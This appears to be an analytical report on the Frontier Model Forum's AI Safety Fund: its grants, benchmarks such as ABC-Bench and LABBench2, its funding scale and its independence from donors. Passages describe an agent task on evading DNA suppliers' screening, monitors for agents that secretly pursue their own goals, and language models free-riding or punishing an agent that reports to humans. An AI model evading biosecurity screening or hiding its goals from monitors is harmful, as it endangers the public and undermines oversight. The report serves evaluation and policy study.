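Delay is especially harmful in this field because the research has to be about frontier models. Suppose a team applied in January 2025 to test the best model then available, and a better one came out that March. Under the Forum's definition, the older model would stop being a frontier model in March 2026, once the better one had been in wide use for 12 months. If the team got a decision within two months, it could finish its year of work by then. If the award came in November 2025, the older model would lose its status about four months into the project.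 The team could switch to a newer model, but it might have to redesign its tests and redo its budget. Some of the people it had planned to hire might also have taken other jobs during the wait.

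## What the grants paid for and what came of them

The AI Safety Fund has made 23 grants. Most of those with a known subject pay for tests of what AI models can do in biology or computer security. The best-documented results come from SecureBio and FutureHouse, two American non-profits that have published benchmarks related to their grants, but neither benchmark's paper names the fund as a supporter. The 11 teams in the second round won grants in November 2025 for projects of up to a year, so many are probably still working on them.

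### The first 12 grantees

Meridian had promised to name the first grantees in July 2024, but the names seem to have come out in November, in an update on the fund's old website. The Frontier Model Forum still lists that update among the news on its page about the fund. In its December 2025 announcement, the Forum linked to the update for the "initial cohort" but named only the 11 newer grantees.

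Two of the first 12 recipients are known from the benchmarks they finished. SecureBio, which works on biological risks, made the one on virology, and Nemesys Insights, a research company, made the one on bacterial threats. The Forum hasn't identified the other ten recipients or their projects in its announcements. If those ten grants matched the first round's average, they were worth about $3.3 million, more than a third of everything the fund has awarded.

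The virology benchmark is almost certainly the Virology Capabilities Test, which SecureBio published in April 2025, two months before the Forum reported that the work was complete. Its questions are about troubleshooting difficult virology experiments. That is a good subject for a safety test because much of what experienced scientists know about failed experiments isn't in textbooks. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from SecureBio, reports that models did better than human experts on the test.

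This was an important finding, but a model that gives good advice about an experiment may still be unable to carry one out. Liu and colleagues point out that question-and-answer tests measure what a model knows, but not whether it can use that knowledge in research with many steps and several pieces of software. SecureBio's second grant is for testing whether AI agents can do this.

### The biology projects

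The Forum announced the second round as a list of titles, without aims or methods, but most of the titles make the research question fairly clear.

The California Institute of Technology won a grant for BioSentinel, an AI system for detecting "protein mimetic biothreats", presumably proteins that imitate dangerous natural ones. The biosecurity call's looser rules allowed a project that defends against misuse rather than testing a chatbot. Any such detector has to balance missed threats against false alarms. If it wrongly flagged 1% of 100,000 harmless proteins, someone would have to investigate 1,000 false alarms.

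Faculty AI, a British company, is working on automated red-teaming for biosecurity risks. Red-teaming by human experts is slow and expensive, and an AI company that releases a new model every few months would have to hire the experts again each time, whereas it could rerun a program overnight. Judging the answers is the hard part. A program with too little biological knowledge built in may overstate the risk by classifying confident nonsense as dangerous advice, or miss a useful hint that a virologist would have noticed.

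The other two biology grants went to SecureBio and FutureHouse.

### SecureBio's test of AI agents

SecureBio's second grant funds evaluations of whether AI agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. ABC-Bench fits that description closely. SecureBio presented it in 2026 at the International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the field's main conferences.

The benchmark has three tasks. In the first, an agent designs short pieces of DNA that will join into a longer one, a routine job in molecular biology. The second tests whether it can get round the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. In the third, it writes a program that makes a laboratory robot join pieces of DNA. The agent can write and run code, and for the last two tasks it can also search the web. Software then checks the agent's work against a list of criteria and gives partial credit for each one met.

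Liu and colleagues tested each of eight models ten times on each task. They also hired biologists who had a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, and at least two years of Python programming experience. The biologists had up to five hours per task, could not use AI, and earned $200 for each task they finished. Between 9 and 13 of them attempted each task, and together they spent 175 hours on the work.

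The table shows the average scores, where 1 is perfect. The averages leave out any attempts that a model refused.

| | DNA design | Supplier checks | Laboratory robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.96 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.71* | refused over 90% | 0.93 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.70* | refused all | 1.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.00* | refused all | 0.90 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.94 | 0.78 | 1.00 |
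| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | refused all | 0.73 |
| Qwen3.5 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.75 | 0.44 | 0.73 |
| Human experts | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.20 |

\* The model refused at least half of its attempts.

Liu and colleagues conclude that all eight models outperformed the median expert on all three tasks. But three of the models refused every attempt at the task on supplier checks, so the conclusion can only be true of the models that gave answers.

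The comparison with experts is also weaker than it sounds. On the DNA design task, the published percentiles indicate that one of the 12 experts got everything right and four scored about 0.75. Those five scores add up to 4, which divided by 12 gives the whole group's average of 0.33, so the other seven experts must have scored zero or very close to it. The median was therefore also about zero, and a model could beat it by getting almost anything right.

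Most of these biologists are probably much better at designing DNA than their scores suggest. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, an expert would normally use a dedicated design tool or work by hand, but the benchmark required them to write a program. Several experts' programs contained errors even after the researchers corrected simple slips such as wrong indentation. The experts also got no feedback between tasks, though it might have prompted them to spend more time checking their answers. If people could work in their usual way, the test would be fairer and the models might still score higher, but the gap would probably be smaller.

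SecureBio had worded the task on supplier checks to hide its purpose, but the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in the test recognised it and refused. This is a good sign for their safeguards, but nobody can tell from ABC-Bench how well those models would do the task if someone got past the safeguards. The fund's preference for research on released models has a drawback here, because the models with the best safeguards are the hardest for outsiders to measure.

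Refusals also affect the scores that do exist. If a model refuses six attempts out of ten and does the other four perfectly, it scores 1.00, although a user would have got what she wanted only four times. The score is a reasonable measure of the model's ability, but it overstates what people can get the model to do.

The researchers also tested the robot task in a real laboratory. They gave o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model, photographs of the robot and the instructions for a commercial DNA kit, and a human assistant loaded its programs onto the machine. Whenever a program failed to run, the assistant passed the error message back to the model, which usually fixed the problem at once. All three experiments produced the right DNA. The model did better than in the simulation, probably because it was shown its mistakes, whereas in the simulation it didn't always check its own work. Simulation scores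 can therefore understate what a model achieves with a little human help, though this test covered only one model carrying out a standard procedure three times.

ABC-Bench covers only some of the steps in any larger project, and its scores can't be combined into a probability of success. An agent that succeeded 80% of the time at each of five steps would complete all five about 33% of the time. But with partial credit, an average score of 0.8 could also mean that every attempt failed just one of the criteria, in which case the agent might never complete even the first step.

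### FutureHouse's benchmark for biology research

FutureHouse, which develops AI for scientific research, received a grant for benchmarks of AI-driven experimental design. The closest published work is *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,912 tasks from everyday biology research, such as finding a result in a paper, looking something up in a database or working out why an experiment failed. FutureHouse's name is on the dataset, but only three of the 12 authors list it as an employer, while 11 list Edison Scientific, a company.

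Experts with a doctorate or studying for one wrote most of the questions about scientific literature and laboratory protocols. For the protocol questions, an expert added an error, such as a wrong incubation temperature, to real laboratory instructions. The model gets the altered instructions and a description of the bad result, and has to find the cause.

The questions are harder than those in the benchmark's 2024 version, partly because models no longer choose from a list of answers. Guessing among four options would get about a quarter of the questions right. Laurent and colleagues also made many tasks more realistic. In one version of the questions about scientific figures, the model gets only the figure. In another it gets the whole paper, and in a third it has to find the paper itself.

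Models were 26% to 46% less accurate than on the old benchmark, depending on the model and the type of task. Those tested included Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT 5.2 Pro. They were impressive at reading a figure they were given but much less reliable when they had to find it first. Web search and the ability to run code helped with many tasks, but the models still had difficulty with specialised databases.

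GPT 5.2 Pro's results on tasks with files are too low because it could not receive certain file types through the connection the researchers used. The main comparison is with the older benchmark, so it shows that the questions got harder but not how well a working biologist would do on them. The new benchmark also leaves out physical experiments and projects that last for weeks.

LABBench2 has little on experimental design, the subject of the grant. Only 14 of its tasks ask for a full experimental plan, and all 14 are about cloning DNA. One more correct answer raises a model's score on these tasks by 7 percentage points. If the grant was meant to produce a thorough test of how well AI plans experiments, LABBench2 is at most a start, and FutureHouse may be working on something else that fits the grant's title better.

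It is also debatable whether LABBench2 is safety research. None of its categories is about harmful requests, and Laurent and colleagues hope it will help people build better research tools. They also list the abilities that developers should work on first. But a model's general laboratory skill is part of any estimate of how dangerous it could be, and measuring that skill with harmless tasks is safer than using hazardous ones. A benchmark like this serves both purposes, but AI companies already have a strong commercial reason to pay for building better research tools. A safety fund adds most when it pays for work that companies don't have a strong commercial reason to fund.

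### The cybersecurity projects

All three cybersecurity projects are about measuring risk, and at least two of them involve human participants.

Morgan State University, in Baltimore, is running an uplift study that compares how people perform in cybersecurity operations with and without AI tools. The project's title doesn't limit the work to attack or defence, so the result could matter for both. A large uplift is not necessarily bad news if AI helps defenders as much as attackers.

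Nemesys Insights is building a benchmark on industrial control systems and running an uplift study, which measures how much a model helps people, alongside it. Industrial control systems are the computers that run machinery in places like power stations and waterworks, where a successful attack can do physical damage. Doing both is a good idea because it could show whether benchmark scores predict how much help a model gives. If they do, companies could run the benchmark on every new model and repeat the more expensive human study only occasionally. If they don't, the benchmark isn't much use as a warning.

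Researchers know little about that connection, even in biology, where they have studied it most. According to *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), a randomised trial of novices, benchmarks don't measure whether a beginner can get expert-level help from a model or apply it during long, complicated work. Few earlier studies involved real laboratory work, and those tended to be short or have ten or fewer participants.

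Small studies are a problem because people differ so much in skill. Suppose 30% of participants can complete an exercise without AI and 45% can with it. A study would need about 160 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference by the usual statistical standard. An average second-round grant would provide less than $1,500 per person for recruitment, pay, equipment and analysis. That may be enough for a short exercise with students, but probably not for one that takes professional engineers several days. A smaller study can still detect a very large effect, but if it finds no effect, the AI may have made no difference or the study may have had too few participants to detect one.

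The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is evaluating the cybersecurity risks of agents that can interact with a computer. Such an agent may be able to operate programs and websites much as a person does. A test made up of written questions would not measure that ability, so this project could fill a gap.

### The projects on agents and safeguards

The remaining four projects are less about measuring what a model knows and more about how it behaves and how people can control it.

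Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI, is building monitors to catch agents that secretly pursue goals of their own. The monitors use only what can be observed from outside the model. FAR.AI, a safety research non-profit, is measuring what it calls the safety-adversary gap in language models, which is apparently the difference between a model's safety in normal use and its safety when someone is trying to misuse it.

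The Institute for Decentralized AI, part of the Cosmos Institute, is studying how to supervise large networks of agents without relying on a single overseer. One difficulty is the volume of messages. If 1,000 agents each send 100 messages a day, a person who needs ten seconds to read each one would take nearly 280 hours to read a single day's messages. Several overseers can share the work, but then somebody has to make sure that they apply the same standards and don't all miss a problem spread across several parts of the network.

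The University of Toronto's project is on the role of sanctions in groups of AI agents. Economists often use a public goods game to study sanctions among people. Suppose four players have $10 each and can put any amount into a shared pot, which the organiser doubles and divides equally. If everyone puts in $10, they all end up with $20. But each dollar a player contributes brings her back only 50 cents, so she does better by keeping her money while the others contribute. Sanctions let players punish anyone who holds back, usually at some cost to themselves. The Toronto team is studying the role of such punishments when the players are language models.

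The question is sensible because companies may soon have agents from different developers working together with nobody in charge of all of them. If agents learn to stop each other from misbehaving, people will have less to supervise. But they might also punish the wrong behaviour, for example by shutting out an agent that reports a problem to a human.

A Toronto research group had already published related work. Its *Research Line* page lists a study by Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, who put nine frontier models into games where the ethical choice conflicted with the profitable one. None of the models behaved morally throughout, and their choices depended on factors such as the game's structure and the opponent's behavior. The page also lists *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025). According to its full title, models that reason at length before they answer became free-riders in public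 goods games, which suggests that better reasoning doesn't automatically make an agent more cooperative.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* came out in June 2025, five months before the fund made its second round of awards, so it can't be a result of the grant. It may have helped Toronto get the grant, if the same group applied.

### How much the fund can take credit for

The fund's link to most of this research is unclear. The strongest evidence is for SecureBio's virology benchmark, which the Forum itself reported that the fund had supported. The later papers don't name the fund in their acknowledgements. Liu and colleagues thank Sentinel Bio, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and "additional collaborator organizations" for funding ABC-Bench. The AI Safety Fund may be one of the unnamed organisations, but otherwise ABC-Bench matches SecureBio's grant only in subject. In *LABBench2*, Laurent and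 colleagues thank the experts who wrote the questions and mention no funder.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* lists many funders, but not the AI Safety Fund. One of them is Schmidt Sciences, a donor to the fund, which supported the paper through a separate grant programme. So a paper that credits one of the fund's donors may not have been paid for by the fund.

ABC-Bench is the best evidence that any grantee's work has affected company testing. Anthropic referred to its tasks in the safety report for Claude 4 in May 2025, and OpenAI did the same for ChatGPT Agent, GPT-5 and its open-weight gpt-oss models that July and August. The fund was meant to produce outside tests that more than one company uses, and few benchmarks get that far. A mention in a safety report shows that the company took the test seriously enough to run it, but not that the result changed a decision about the model.

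However, all four reports came out before the Forum made its awards in November 2025. SecureBio had therefore built the tasks, and persuaded two of the fund's donors to use them, without the second grant. The first grant may have helped indirectly by keeping a team together, though the Forum credits it only with the virology benchmark. The second may be paying for more tasks, which Liu and colleagues are developing to cover a wider range of abilities. Those would fit the grant's title at least as well as the three published tasks.

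The timing also makes it unclear whether the grant paid for LABBench2, which came out about six months after the awards. By then, its experts had written and reviewed many hundreds of questions. Much of that work had probably begun before FutureHouse knew it would get the money. The grant could have paid for the final stages, or for a separate project that hasn't appeared yet.

The grants may still have been useful. A funder with a one-year limit will often back teams that are already doing good work, and a grant for one project may free another donor's money for the next. But when several donors support the same work, the fund's own contribution is hard to isolate. If three donors each pay a third of the cost of a benchmark and each reports it as a success, a reader who adds up their reports will count one benchmark as three. The contribution that matters is the work that would not have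 happened without the fund, and outsiders would need to see the grantees' budgets to estimate that.

Security precautions make it harder to judge what the grants produced. A hazard review delayed the bacterial benchmark, and Liu and colleagues withheld the instructions for their most sensitive task. Both precautions are reasonable, and a secret test can be more useful than a public one because developers can't train their models on the answers, even by accident. But only people who have the test can check its quality. The Forum could help by reporting which companies use a withheld benchmark and whether independent experts have reviewed it, without revealing any of the questions.

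The laboratory trial that the Forum announced with Sentinel Bio also causes confusion, because its design resembles that of *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Even if they are the same study, it would count as work the Forum funded directly, not as an AI Safety Fund grant.

As of August 2026, the fund's page on the Frontier Model Forum's website listed no public standards, papers or datasets that had come out of its grants. Meridian had promised in April 2024 that research outcomes would be publicly available on the fund's website. The Forum could keep that promise at almost no cost by asking each grantee to name the fund in its publications, as many research funders do, and keeping a list of the results with a note on anything it has to withhold. Without such a list, a reader who wants to know what more than $9 million in grants produced has to search for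 each grantee separately and guess which of its papers the fund helped to pay for.

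## Whether the fund is large enough

The AI Safety Fund's $10 million was enough to start about two dozen research projects. It isn't enough to repeat expensive tests each time a company releases a new model. The donors have added little since 2023, although the AI companies among them have grown much larger. But a bigger fund would still have had other problems. The fund took two years to award most of what it had, and money alone can't buy the access to models that some tests need.

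### The criticism in 2023

Kyle Barr of the technology site Gizmodo called the fund's $10 million "paltry" in the same week it was announced. He compared it with the billions of dollars Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and the $4 billion Amazon had recently put into Anthropic. The fund equaled 0.25% of Amazon's investment. A short Gizmodo item promoting his story, *Google and Microsoft clearly don’t actually care about the dangers of AI*, presented the $10 million as what the companies were willing to spend on research into adequate regulations.

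The comparison is striking, but Barr misunderstood what the fund was for. He described it as money to "steward the entire world on ethical AI" and thought it would rely on the companies' existing teams. It was for outside researchers, mainly to develop tests of dangerous capabilities. $10 million might be a reasonable budget for a first set of tests, though it would be far too little for the purpose Barr described. The companies also spent money on safety outside the fund.

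### The fund compared with company revenue

Anthropic's growth shows how much the comparison depends on the year. The company published its accounts in October 2026, when it filed to go public. The revenue figures below are from Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026), and the percentages are calculated from them.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue | $10 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million | 24% |
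| 2024 | $386 million | 2.6% |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion | 0.2% |
| First half of 2026 | $16.29 billion | 0.06% |

In 2023 the fund was worth about a quarter of Anthropic's annual revenue. An eighth of the fund, or $1.25 million, would have been 3% of that revenue, a serious sum for a company that already spent far more on computing than it earned. The same contribution would have been trivial for Google or Microsoft even then.

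By 2026, $10 million would have been a trivial amount for all four companies. Anthropic's revenue was about $17 billion in the third quarter, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026). At that rate, Anthropic takes in $10 million in less than 80 minutes.

OpenAI's figure is less certain. *Scoop* (Mills, 2026), a September Axios report based on unnamed sources, put its annual recurring revenue near $70 billion, or $10 million every 75 minutes. But *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (EconoTimes, 2026) put the company's annualized revenue at about $50 billion at the end of November, unchanged from two months earlier. The Axios figure may have been too high, or the two reports may have measured slightly different things. At $50 billion a year, OpenAI would take in $10 million about every 105 minutes.

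Spending on computing is a closer comparison than revenue, because it is a large part of what companies pay to build and run the models that the fund's grantees test. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). At that rate, $10 million would have covered just under five hours of spending.

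Spread over the three years so far, the $10 million comes to about $3.3 million a year. Even if the four companies had paid all of it in equal shares, each would have spent about $830,000 a year, which OpenAI takes in about every nine minutes at its November revenue rate.

### What the ratios leave out

These ratios compare the whole fund with one company at a time, although the money came from eight donors in mostly unknown shares. OpenAI's only known contribution is the $1 million that its non-profit gave in 2024, which equals about ten minutes of OpenAI's current revenue. Comparing OpenAI with the full $10 million therefore makes it look more generous than the known figures support.

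The percentages in the table also compare a gift promised in 2023 with the income of 2026. Anthropic took in nearly 400 times as much in the first half of 2026 as in the whole of 2023. A fund that had grown at the same rate would now be worth about $4 billion, far more than the researchers who build these tests could sensibly use. The falling percentages show that the donors did not raise their contributions as the companies grew, but they don't show how much money is needed for outside testing.

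High revenue doesn't mean an AI company has money to spare for research grants. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 but an operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026), so any money it gives away has to come from investors.

A company can also report a large loss and still have money to spare. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had made a net loss of $80.7 billion, but $72.4 billion of that was an accounting charge that arose because the company's shares had become more valuable. As The Indian Express explained, the charge did not represent cash spent on running the business, and the operating loss was only $693 million. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary in his AI newsletter, the company has $131 billion on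 hand. That is more than ten thousand times the value of the whole fund.

Anthropic could therefore afford a much bigger fund. Whether researchers need one depends on what the work costs and how many people can do it.

### What other funders give

A better comparison is with a programme run by Schmidt Sciences, one of the fund's donors. In early 2025 it launched a separate programme on the science of AI safety, with $10 million for 27 projects, according to *CS professors Daniel Kang and Bo Li join Schmidt Sciences AI Safety*, a University of Illinois news article (Adams, 2025). The AI Safety Fund's eight donors had together promised about as much. The Schmidt programme's average of $370,000 per project is close to the $400,000 average of the AI Safety Fund's 23 grants.

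Schmidt Sciences aimed to support basic research and the AI Safety Fund mostly aimed to support tests, but the two programmes overlap. One of the 27 Schmidt Sciences projects, led by the Illinois computer scientist Daniel Kang, assesses whether AI agents can carry out complex cyberattacks. The AI Safety Fund later gave Kang's university a grant to evaluate the cybersecurity risks of agents that use computers.

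Michael Belinsky, who leads the Schmidt Sciences programme, called AI safety "underfunded by philanthropy, commercial AI labs, and the government". People who run grant programmes tend to favour more funding for their field, but his criticism extended to AI companies, four of which had contributed to the fund alongside his employer.

Since then, some philanthropic programmes have become much larger. In 2026, Schmidt Sciences invited proposals for grants of up to $5 million or more (Griffin, 2026, *Schmidt Sciences Offers Up to $5M for Trustworthy AI Research*). One $5 million grant would nearly equal the AI Safety Fund's entire second round. The same year, the Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Fund for Multi-Agent Safety* offered researchers up to $1 million over one or two years. It covers a single branch of the field, which concerns what happens when many AI agents interact. The AI Safety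 Fund has made two known grants in that branch, to the University of Toronto and the Institute for Decentralized AI. If they were of average size, they totalled a little under $1 million.

In 2023, $10 million was a respectable sum for outside research on AI safety, though small for the companies. By 2026, a single specialised topic had a budget of that size.

### How many tests the money buys

The fund's own grant offers are the best available guide to what a test costs. The fund expected a biosecurity or cybersecurity project, whether a benchmark or an uplift study, to cost between $350,000 and $600,000. At those prices, $10 million pays for 16 to 28 projects, before any administrative costs.

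Benchmarks are cheaper to repeat than uplift studies. SecureBio paid biologists $200 for each task they finished in its ABC-Bench study. With three tasks and at most 13 people attempting each, the payments came to less than $8,000, so most of the cost of such a benchmark is presumably researchers' time and computing. Once the benchmark exists, running it on a new model is cheap. For an uplift study, researchers have to recruit and supervise a large group of people, and they must pay much of that cost again for each newer model they study.

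In the AI Safety Fund's *AISF Cybersecurity RFP* (2024), Meridian asked for tests of three abilities: exploiting new security weaknesses, automating complex attacks, and adapting existing attack code. If the four founding companies each released two major models a year, running an uplift study of each ability on every model would take 24 studies a year. At the average size of a second-round grant, a rough estimate of their cost is over $11 million a year for cybersecurity alone.

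The donors never promised testing on that scale, and a sensible funder would probably save human studies for the most worrying results. The fund could pay to invent tests and run a few human studies, but it could not keep those studies up to date.

### The expectation of more money

In 2023, defenders of the fund could fairly reply that its critics were judging a first instalment. The trade news site Mobile World Live described the pledge as "an initial $10 million", and the companies said they expected other partners to contribute. Funders also often start small to find out whether a programme works.

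The argument that the fund would grow is much weaker three years later. In August 2026, the Frontier Model Forum still credited the same eight donors, and even the $12 million in its annual report would be an increase of only about a fifth over the initial $10 million.

The donors may have had good reasons not to add more money. The fund still had over $7 million in cash when Meridian closed, so more may have seemed unnecessary. Some donors have also paid for outside research in other ways. OpenAI, for example, has contributed to the Alignment Project, a UK-led programme for independent research. The fund's unchanged size therefore doesn't prove that its donors lost interest in outside research.

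### Whether researchers could have used more

Another funder's experience suggests that a larger fund would not have had to pay for weaker projects. This counts against a further possible defence of the fund's size, that few teams were able to do this work in 2023.

The Foresight Institute opened an AI safety grants programme in August 2023, two months before the companies announced their fund. It later appealed for donations on Manifund, a crowdfunding site for charitable projects. By then it had given $440,000 to ten projects and turned down 12 others it considered worth funding. Those 12 had asked for between $890,000 and $3.1 million in total. Many of the ten winners had received only the minimum they asked for, and Foresight thought they could have made good use of $2.4 million. By its own estimates, it could meet 8% to 13% of the worthwhile demand.

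Foresight was asking for money, so it had a reason to emphasise how much it could not fund. Its topics also differed from the AI Safety Fund's. But even if it overestimated the demand by half, it could have spent several times its budget.

The fund's open calls provide more direct evidence. The Frontier Model Forum chose 11 projects from over 100 proposals, so it rejected at least 90. If a quarter of the rejected proposals were good enough to fund, they would have cost over $10 million at the average size of a second-round grant, and the fund would have needed to be about twice as large to pay for them.

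The Forum called the proposals "competitive" but did not say what share of the rejected ones it would have funded with more money. Nobody outside the Forum knows whether that share was a quarter, a half or almost none. A call that offers up to $600,000 will attract some speculative bids, and one team may send several. Some rejected teams may also have found money elsewhere, in which case a larger fund would only have replaced another donor's money.

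The money left over suggests that the fund is large enough. In the AI Safety Fund's *AISF Biosecurity RFP*, Meridian said it would consider funding more than the planned 8 to 10 projects in biosecurity and cybersecurity if the proposals were good enough. The Forum seems to have made no more than eight grants in those fields. It had perhaps $2.4 million left, enough for five more grants of average size, but kept the money for narrowly scoped projects on urgent problems.

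If the Forum had received dozens of excellent proposals, leaving that money unspent would have been odd. The reviewers may have thought the next five were too weak, or the Forum may have preferred to choose the remaining topics itself. The Forum may also have had less money available than the estimate suggests. But if the estimate is right, lack of money does not explain why the twelfth-best proposal was not funded.

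The pace of spending also suggests that money wasn't the main limit in the early years. The fund awarded about $9.2 million in the 25 months between its launch and November 2025, or $4.4 million a year. Nearly half of that was awarded in the first round, about five months after the launch. The fund then made no awards for about 19 months, while most of its money remained unspent. If the donors had given twice as much and Meridian had run the fund in the same way, the extra money would have remained unspent too.

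Over 100 teams or individuals were asking for money during those months, and Meridian's collapse caused some of the delay, so the slow pace doesn't show that researchers had no use for the money. A larger fund might also have justified permanent staff and regular rounds of grants, which would have made it faster. The slow pace is evidence against giving more money to the fund as it was then, but not against spending more on the research.

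### Access and computing credits

Some outside researchers may need help from AI companies more than they need cash. *AI labs can boost external safety research*, an online post, lists several kinds. Companies can let outsiders try a model before its release, fine-tune it (train it further for a particular purpose), or examine its internal activity. They can also provide "helpful-only" versions, which lack the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and API credits, which are prepaid use of a model through the company's software interface.

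For some projects, access to a company's models is worth more than any grant. Some models refused SecureBio's task on DNA suppliers' checks, so it could not measure them. A bigger grant would not have solved this, but helpful-only versions of those models would have. Providing them would cost the companies little money, although they would need to be sure that the researchers could keep the models secure.

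But this argument justifies a small fund only if the companies gave generous access instead of cash. According to the same post, Anthropic had given free API access to some grantees of Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, and credits of $1,000 or sometimes more to some other researchers. With one exception, it had not let outsiders fine-tune its models or given them deeper access. That list may be out of date. But the average second-round grant from the AI Safety Fund is worth more than $400,000, so credits of about $1,000 could not make up for a shortage of grants.

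Researchers generally need both money and access to the models they study. Kang's project for Schmidt Sciences came with a grant, computing from the non-profit Center for AI Safety, and API access from OpenAI. The AI Safety Fund's calls for proposals offered only grants.

It isn't clear how much access different tests require. Another Schmidt Sciences project, led by Bo Li at Illinois, is studying this. If her team finds that ordinary access is enough for most evaluations, money matters more than the companies' defenders might think. But if serious tests need deep access, a larger fund under the same rules would mostly pay for more of the easier tests.

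### Research inside the companies

The companies do much of their safety work themselves, so a fund for outsiders was always going to be a small part of their effort. OpenAI argues that companies like itself are in a "unique position" to do alignment research (research on making AI systems do what people intend) that requires frontier models and a lot of computing power. It says independent researchers often find such work difficult.

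Schmidt Sciences, a charity, agrees on its programme page, *Advancing the Fundamental Science of Trustworthy AI*, that leading AI companies do most of the safety research on the largest models, but it sees this as a reason to fund academics. Companies have less incentive to pay for basic safety research than for better products, especially when the benefits come slowly or are shared across the whole industry. Outsiders also find the work difficult partly because they lack the models and computing power that OpenAI mentions, and the companies could give them more of both.

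Comparing the fund with the companies' own safety budgets would be more useful than comparing it with their revenue, but none of the four seems to publish a total. A total would also be hard to calculate, because some safety measures, such as a filter that stops a chatbot from giving dangerous advice, are also part of the product. Other safety costs would never appear in a research budget. The Indian Express, citing Anthropic's share filing, reported that the company delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns. Such a delay could easily cost more than the whole fund, but it doesn't pay for any outside research.

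The filing may not be a reliable guide to Anthropic's priorities. Mowshowitz thinks the company is downplaying both the danger of AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, in order to look like a normal business to investors. If he is right, Anthropic may be willing to spend more on safety than investors would guess from the filing.

Even a very large internal budget would not replace the fund, because the public would still have to trust the company's account of its own results. Suppose a company spends $100 million a year on testing its own models and gives $1 million to outsiders. The $100 million may buy better tests, because the company's staff have full access and plenty of computing power, but only the $1 million pays for anyone else to check the results.

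## Whether the fund is independent of the companies that pay for it

The AI Safety Fund was only partly independent of its donors at the start, and it has become less so since 2025. An outside charity used to hold the money and run the competition, but the Frontier Model Forum, whose only voting members are AI companies, now runs the fund itself. Nobody seems to have documented a case of a donor interfering with a grant, but the fund publishes so little about its decisions that interference could easily go unnoticed.

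Donors can influence research without telling anyone what to conclude, by choosing the topics or the researchers, deciding which models outsiders may test, or delaying or blocking publication. The fund's rules cover some of these kinds of influence much better than others.

### The promise to critics

In its 2024 calls for proposals, the AI Safety Fund described itself as "independent of its funders" and promised that critical views of them "will not preclude" an award. Without that promise, a researcher who had attacked OpenAI in the press might not have applied, assuming that a fund with OpenAI's money in it would reject her. But the promise rules out only automatic rejection, and a reviewer could still give her a lower mark because of her views. It also covers only her views when she applies, and a company has more to fear from the results she publishes later.

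A conflict-of-interest policy and a template grant agreement should cover those situations. Meridian linked to both in each call but did not summarise their terms, and the Frontier Model Forum mentions neither on its current page about the fund. Readers therefore can't learn from the Forum's public account whether a donor can see a draft paper, ask for changes or end a grant early.

Applicants had to be eligible under the conflict-of-interest policy, so the policy presumably covered their ties to the donors or to people at the fund. Rules for reviewers matter more. An OpenAI employee shouldn't score a proposal to test OpenAI's models, or one to test Google's, since OpenAI could gain from a rival's bad result. When the donors compete, a reviewer from any of them has a conflict of interest over almost every proposal.

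The grant agreement probably doesn't let the funder veto publication. Four of the 11 winners in the second round are universities, and research universities generally refuse contracts that allow a veto. The agreement could still let the funder read drafts or ask for a delay. Many ordinary research contracts allow this, and it does little harm if the delay is short and the researcher can ignore the comments.

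### Choosing the topics

The companies had the most obvious influence over the topics. When they launched the fund, they decided it would mainly support evaluations and red-teaming for dangerous capabilities. The Frontier Model Forum later published Meridian's invitation for researchers to comment on the agenda, but neither organisation has said who chose the 15 topics in the open calls.

The AI Safety Fund's calls on biosecurity and AI agents include reading lists, which give some idea of whose work shaped the calls. At least five of the 16 entries are by donors or their staff. The biosecurity list includes papers from Anthropic and OpenAI, and the agents list includes the same Anthropic paper, a different one from OpenAI and one from Microsoft researchers. These companies publish much of the research in the field, so their presence on the lists isn't suspicious in itself.

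Meridian also asked for research that could produce unwelcome findings for companies that sell AI models. It sought evidence that models could help somebody steal a pathogen or automate a cyberattack. It also wanted to know whether watermarks on AI-generated content survive deliberate attempts to remove them. The companies had promised at the White House to develop such watermarking tools.

The bigger restriction is that all three calls were for technical research. A study of whether a company had kept its safety promises would not have qualified, nor would one on whether competition leads companies to rush their testing. The promise to critics protects them only if they work on an approved subject. Many of the topics are about what a malicious user might do with a model, so the resulting studies will cover users' behaviour more than the company's.

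The fund's choice of topics is defensible. Tests of dangerous capabilities are useful whatever one thinks of the companies. Other funders can, and probably should, pay for research on corporate behaviour, because few people would trust a study of Google's conduct that Google had helped to pay for. But policymakers may mistake the fund's topics for a neutral list of what matters most in AI safety.

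### Choosing the grantees

Even under Meridian, the companies may have had a say in who received money. At the launch, the Frontier Model Forum promised that the advisory committee would include "experts from AI companies". Such experts can spot a proposal that repeats unpublished work or wouldn't run on a real system. But if they also vote, the companies that pay for the fund are helping to decide who examines their products.

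The Frontier Model Forum wrote on an earlier version of its fund page that Meridian Prime administered the fund independently. On the current version, the Forum writes that it manages the fund directly, and it uses the word "independent" only for the research. This is more accurate, because a grantee can still do independent work with a company's money, but the Forum can't credibly claim that the selection of grantees is independent of its members.

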